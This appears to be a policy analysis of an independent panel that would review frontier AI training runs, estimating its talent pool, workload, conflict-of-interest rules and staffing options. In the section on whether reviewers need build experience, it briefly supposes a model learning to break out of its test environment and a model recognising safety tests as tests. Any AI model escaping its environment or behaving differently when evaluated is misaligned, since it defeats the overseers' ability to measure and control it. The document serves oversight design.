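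The panel in this example covers five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. It reads the plan for each major run and decides whether the run may start. It then looks at results from several checkpoints and can order changes or a stop. Evaluators do the testing, and the panel questions them about it.

### Twelve seats

| Expertise | Seats | Experience inside a developer | Where else to look |
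|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale training | 2 | Needed | Almost nowhere |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 2 | Needed | Almost nowhere at full scale |
| Alignment testing | 1 | Helpful | Evaluators, government institutes |
| Interpretability | 1 | Helpful | Universities, start-ups |
| Computer security | 1 | Not needed | Cloud companies, banks, intelligence agencies |
| Biology | 1 | Not needed | Universities, public health agencies |
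| Cyber misuse | 1 | Not needed | Security firms, governments |
| Risk assessment | 2 | Not needed | Nuclear power, aviation, insurance |
| Law | 1 | Not needed | Universities, regulators |

The four members with inside experience would handle questions that well-read outsiders can't answer, such as whether findings from small runs will hold at full size. Each of their subjects has two seats, so the two experts can check each other's claims, and one can still serve if the other is recused.

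The other eight seats are much easier to fill, though few people have the right background for alignment testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models. Developers ran 68% of these evaluations themselves, and others ran the remaining 166 or so. The same outside organisations appear in different developers' system cards, and some take money from developers.

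### How many people could fill the four scarce seats

Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, searched LinkedIn for people at IT consultancies who could train a small language model from scratch. They also ran their method on AI developers to check it. Three AI models read the CVs and accepted between 397 and 845 people at OpenAI and between 1,285 and 1,803 at Google DeepMind.

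The final estimates were much lower, at 96 and 237, because the calculation started by assuming that researchers are about as rare at developers as at consultancies. The same method gave an estimate of only nine researchers at Anthropic, which Schons and colleagues themselves call implausible. The raw counts are therefore a better starting point, but they are rough. In a test on 585 CVs, the strictest of the three models missed 41% of the qualified people and wrongly accepted 2.5% of the others. The counts also date from August 2025, and training a small model is a much lower bar than working on a frontier run.

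| Step | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who could train a small model | 1,700 | 2,650 | Sourced: raw CV counts, rounded |
| Add Anthropic, Meta and xAI (50% more; 100% more) | 2,550 | 5,300 | Assumed |
| Keep those who did technical work on a frontier run in the past three years (20%; 40%) | 510 | 2,120 | Assumed |
| Add former staff now outside every developer (10%; 20%) | 561 | 2,544 | Assumed |
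| Remove current developer staff | 51 | 424 | Follows from the rows above |
| Remove shareholders who won't or can't sell (60%; 40%) | 20 | 254 | Assumed |
| Remove those in a cooling-off period (two years; one year) | 7 | 170 | Assumed |
| Remove those whose present work developers fund (40%; 20%) | 4 | 136 | Assumed |
| Remove those whom the panel can't get cleared or their employers can't spare (75%; 60%) | 1 | 54 | Assumed |

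The cooling-off step assumes that experience of a frontier run is out of date after three years and that people leave developers at a steady rate. A one-year wait then removes a third of former staff, and a two-year wait removes two-thirds. Swapping the waits raises the low case to two people and lowers the high case to 27. A four-year wait would remove everyone, because their knowledge would be out of date before the wait ended.

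For the last step, the low case assumes that half of the remaining people could get a security clearance and that half of those could take the time. The high case assumes two-thirds and 60%. Finding the time will get harder as new laws create more work for the same people. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Illinois requires yearly outside audits from 2028, and the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months. Together, these would mean 15 audits a year for five developers.

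One case uses the pessimistic end of every assumption and the other uses the optimistic end, so the true number probably lies well between them. Their geometric mean, the square root of 1 × 54, is about seven.

### A year's work

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives a rough idea of how many runs to expect. Three of the unreleased models it studied finished training between July and October 2026. At that pace Anthropic would finish about nine a year, though some might be too small to need a panel. This section's estimate assumes three major runs per developer each year in the light case and six in the heavy case, or 15 and 30 runs in all.

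It also assumes that each member spends ten days on a run in the light case and 25 in the heavy case. For comparison, one METR tester spent about 15 working days on part of Anthropic's monitoring, and the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent 18 working days in total. Ten days would cover the training plan, two checkpoints and a decision, but would leave little time for anything unexpected.

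| | Light case | Heavy case |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a year | 15 | 30 |
| Days per member per run | 10 | 25 |
| Days a year, all twelve seats | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| Full-time staff, at 220 days a year | 8 | 41 |
| Days a year, four scarce seats | 600 | 3,000 |
| Part-time experts for the scarce seats, at 130 days a year | 5 | 24 |

The last row uses the legal limit for special government employees, such as the members of the US biosecurity board. Twelve such members could work a total of 1,560 days a year, which is too few even in the light case. So the panel couldn't rely, as the biosecurity board does, on professors who work a few days a year. It would need full-time members or a larger group who take turns.

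Seven qualified people would fill the scarce seats in the light case with two people to spare, but less than a third of those in the heavy case.

The panel would also need evaluators. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit at their second level of assurance, in which auditors spend months gathering direct evidence, might cost $1 million or more. At that price, auditing every run would cost at least $15 million to $30 million a year. Reviewing training runs as they happen, as this panel would, belongs to their harder third level.

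### Relaxing one rule at a time

Each row of the table changes one rule and leaves the others alone. The new inputs are all assumptions.

| Change | Low case | High case | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 54 | |
| Help former staff sell their shares | 2 | 81 | Old loyalties remain |
| Let experts with ties advise without voting | 13 advisers | 170 advisers | Voting members may be unable to check the advice |
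| Admit staff of rival developers | about 100 | about 730 | Trade secrets and mutual leniency |
| Borrow one secondee from each developer | 6 | 59 | Secondees go back to the industry |
| Borrow from foreign institutes | 2 | 59 | Few have seen a frontier run |
| Train 20 academics | 8 | 67 | Takes a year or more |
| Use AI assistants | 1 | 54 | Errors that are hard to spot |

**Selling shares.** The estimate assumes that help with selling would raise the proportion of former staff who own no developer shares to 80% in the low case and 90% in the high case. Google and Meta shares are easy to sell, so the help matters most for people from private companies. A developer could agree to buy back a reviewer's shares at its latest valuation. Tax is another obstacle, because US law lets full-time officials defer capital gains tax on investments they sell to avoid a conflict of interest but excludes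 special government employees. Congress could extend the deferral to them at little cost.

Bak-Coleman expects defenders of today's evaluators to point out that former employees have sold their shares, and he replies that the problem is the field's structure and how the public sees it. He is right that selling shares doesn't change whom people trust or where their friends work. But it does remove the chance to make a year's salary from a single vote, and former insiders would hold only four of this panel's twelve votes.

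Staff from the four rival developers would add more people than any other change. If the developer under review employs a fifth of the current staff in the pool, 408 people remain in the low case, and about 100 of them could get clearance and the time. They would also know the most recent methods. But they would be reading a competitor's training plans, which could expose trade secrets and break competition law. Each side would have a reason to be lenient, because the company under review might judge a training run by the reviewers' own employer a few months later. A panel of developers' employees would also go against the spirit of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter.

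**Secondees.** One full-time secondee from each developer would provide 1,100 days of work a year, which is plenty for the scarce seats in the light case. Each would stand aside when the panel reviewed their own employer. US law blocks most such loans from private companies. Secondees also have a stronger tie to a developer than people who hope to work for one, because their employer is holding a job open for them.

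**Foreign institutes.** The estimate adds only one to five people from foreign institutes, although AISI lists ten members of the international network of AI institutes, including those of Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada. The review of the Boeing 737 MAX could rely on regulators from nine other authorities because foreign aviation regulators had certified airliners themselves. No government has approved a frontier training run. The network's joint tests don't provide much of that experience either, because the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, as Adan and colleagues found. Many of the best-qualified people at AISI came from developers, so the pool already includes them. The foreign institutes would be much more useful for the alignment testing and cyber misuse seats.

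A programme could give 20 academics enough computing power to train sizeable models, along with the full records of a developer's past runs. If a third to two-thirds of them reached the standard, the panel would gain between seven and 13 people. The records matter more than the computing power, because they show what normal and abnormal runs look like at full size. The source of the computing power also matters, because a provider can withdraw its credits. For that reason, when Adan and colleagues assessed evaluators' control over their resources, they counted a provider's credits only in part, but a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own.

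There would also be enough candidates outside universities. Schons and colleagues estimate that 403 consultancies employ about 1,121 people who could train a small model, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165. They invited eight firms to a three-day trial of writing code that makes a model forget selected information. Five did well enough for at least a conditional recommendation. Even at $350 an hour, the highest rate any firm charged, a consultant working 130 eight-hour days would cost $364,000.

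But these people can't simply replace experts. Even the best firms preferred to have someone outside set the research direction, and a panel member has to decide for herself what to ask. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that ten thousand less expert evaluators are no substitute for a hundred excellent ones. That claim is about people who write difficult test questions for AI, but it probably also applies to judging a strange result at a checkpoint.

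**AI assistants.** In August 2025, AI agents scored between 30% and 40% on the same consultancy trial, while the three best firms scored over 90%. Agents have improved a lot since, though the ones METR's reviewers used at OpenAI a year later still made mistakes. AI assistants could reduce the work, though they don't add anyone to the pool. If they cut each member's days by 40%, the scarce seats would need three part-time experts instead of five in the light case, and 14 instead of 24 in the heavy one.

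Combining mild changes works better than making one drastic change. Suppose that, in the low case, former staff get help selling their shares, the cooling-off period falls from two years to one, and the panel requires clearances only for members who need to see classified material, which pretraining specialists rarely do. The pool for the scarce seats then grows from one person to eight, enough for the light workload without any current employees of a developer.

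### Advisers without a vote

The panel could also keep strict rules for voting members and relax them for advisers, as the American heart associations do for their treatment guidelines. If former staff could advise regardless of their shares, funding or recent jobs, the panel would have 13 available advisers in the low case and 170 in the high case.

Thirteen advisers could help a good deal. If the panel had one qualified voting member, the other three scarce seats would leave 450 days of work a year for the advisers in the light case, or about 35 days each.

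However, taking away an adviser's vote wouldn't make it legal for her to advise on a company whose shares she owns, because Section 208, the US criminal conflict-of-interest statute, covers government employees who give advice as well as those who make decisions. She would need a waiver, or the panel would have to treat her as an outside witness, much as the biosecurity board treated the flu researchers it questioned.

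Being the only person in the room who understands the evidence may matter more than having a vote. Suppose the training software reports a jump in errors halfway through a run, and an adviser who used to work for the developer says that faulty chips usually cause such jumps. If no voting member can tell whether that is true, the adviser has in effect decided the case.

The panel can reduce this risk by sending the same written question to two advisers who used to work for different developers and having each reply before seeing the other's answer. It should publish the advisers' ties to developers along with its decision and record which findings relied on their advice. This would work best if at least one voting member has worked on a frontier run and can recognise a bad answer.

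### Do reviewers need to have built a model?

Some people would object that the four scarce seats are unnecessary, because a developer that wants to train a dangerous model should have to explain why the run is safe, and an intelligent outsider can evaluate the explanation. Judges decide patent cases without being inventors, and the US nuclear regulator trains college graduates to inspect reactors they could not design.

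The argument is strong for most of a safety case. A risk specialist can notice that two safeguards depend on the same computer, or that the developer measured a danger only in tests the model could recognise as tests. She can ask for the evidence behind a claim and refuse approval if she doesn't get it. Outsiders may also be more willing to ask basic questions. *Key Institutional Considerations* warns that evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and ideas about risk, which could produce a "monoculture" that weakens scrutiny.

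Experience matters when the argument depends on a prediction. Suppose a developer claims that a model won't learn to break out of its test environment at full size, because it didn't in a run a tenth as large. A good outsider would ask how often such predictions have been right. If eight of the last ten were, she knows that the method fails about a fifth of the time, but she can't tell whether the new run resembles the successes or the failures. Someone who has worked on similar runs may be able to.

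The Boeing case suggests that this person doesn't have to build the systems under review. The foreign regulators who thought Boeing had misused a probability figure got their experience by assessing many manufacturers' safety claims. Nobody has that kind of experience with frontier training yet, so for now people who have worked on the runs are the best substitute.

A panel could change that fairly quickly. In the light case, its members would see 15 runs at five developers in their first year, a wider range than most employees of a single developer see. They could also record which predictions failed and use those records to train their successors. The panel would need former developer staff most in its first few years, so it would make sense to relax the conflict rules for the first appointments and tighten them later.

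### Is it impractical to exclude everyone with ties?

In the low case, strict rules leave one person, which supports the view of Charnock and colleagues that banning everyone with past ties is impractical. But most of the estimated loss comes from excluding current staff, who make up 91% of the starting pool in the low case and 83% in the high case, and few people would want them voting on their own employer's run. That leaves 51 former staff in the low case and 424 in the high case, and the choice of rules greatly affects how many of them are eligible.

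The small-pool argument is weaker when developers use it to defend every kind of tie. It doesn't apply to eight of the twelve seats. A shortage of pretraining experts also doesn't justify letting one of them keep $3 million in shares if the panel could arrange a sale. The shortage can justify accepting a candidate's past job, but not a job offer from the company under review, because the panel can ask her to decline the offer.

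The argument also treats the size of the pool as fixed, though it depends partly on whether people have anywhere else to work. A five-expert panel would have to attract about 1% of the 510 current staff in the low case. Paying each expert $1 million a year would cost $5 million, and supporting them through a one-year cooling-off period would cost another $5 million. The $10 million total would use up CAISI's regular budget for a year, but it is small compared with what Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly plan to spend on AI safety. A compulsory version of the proposed common fund could cover the salaries.
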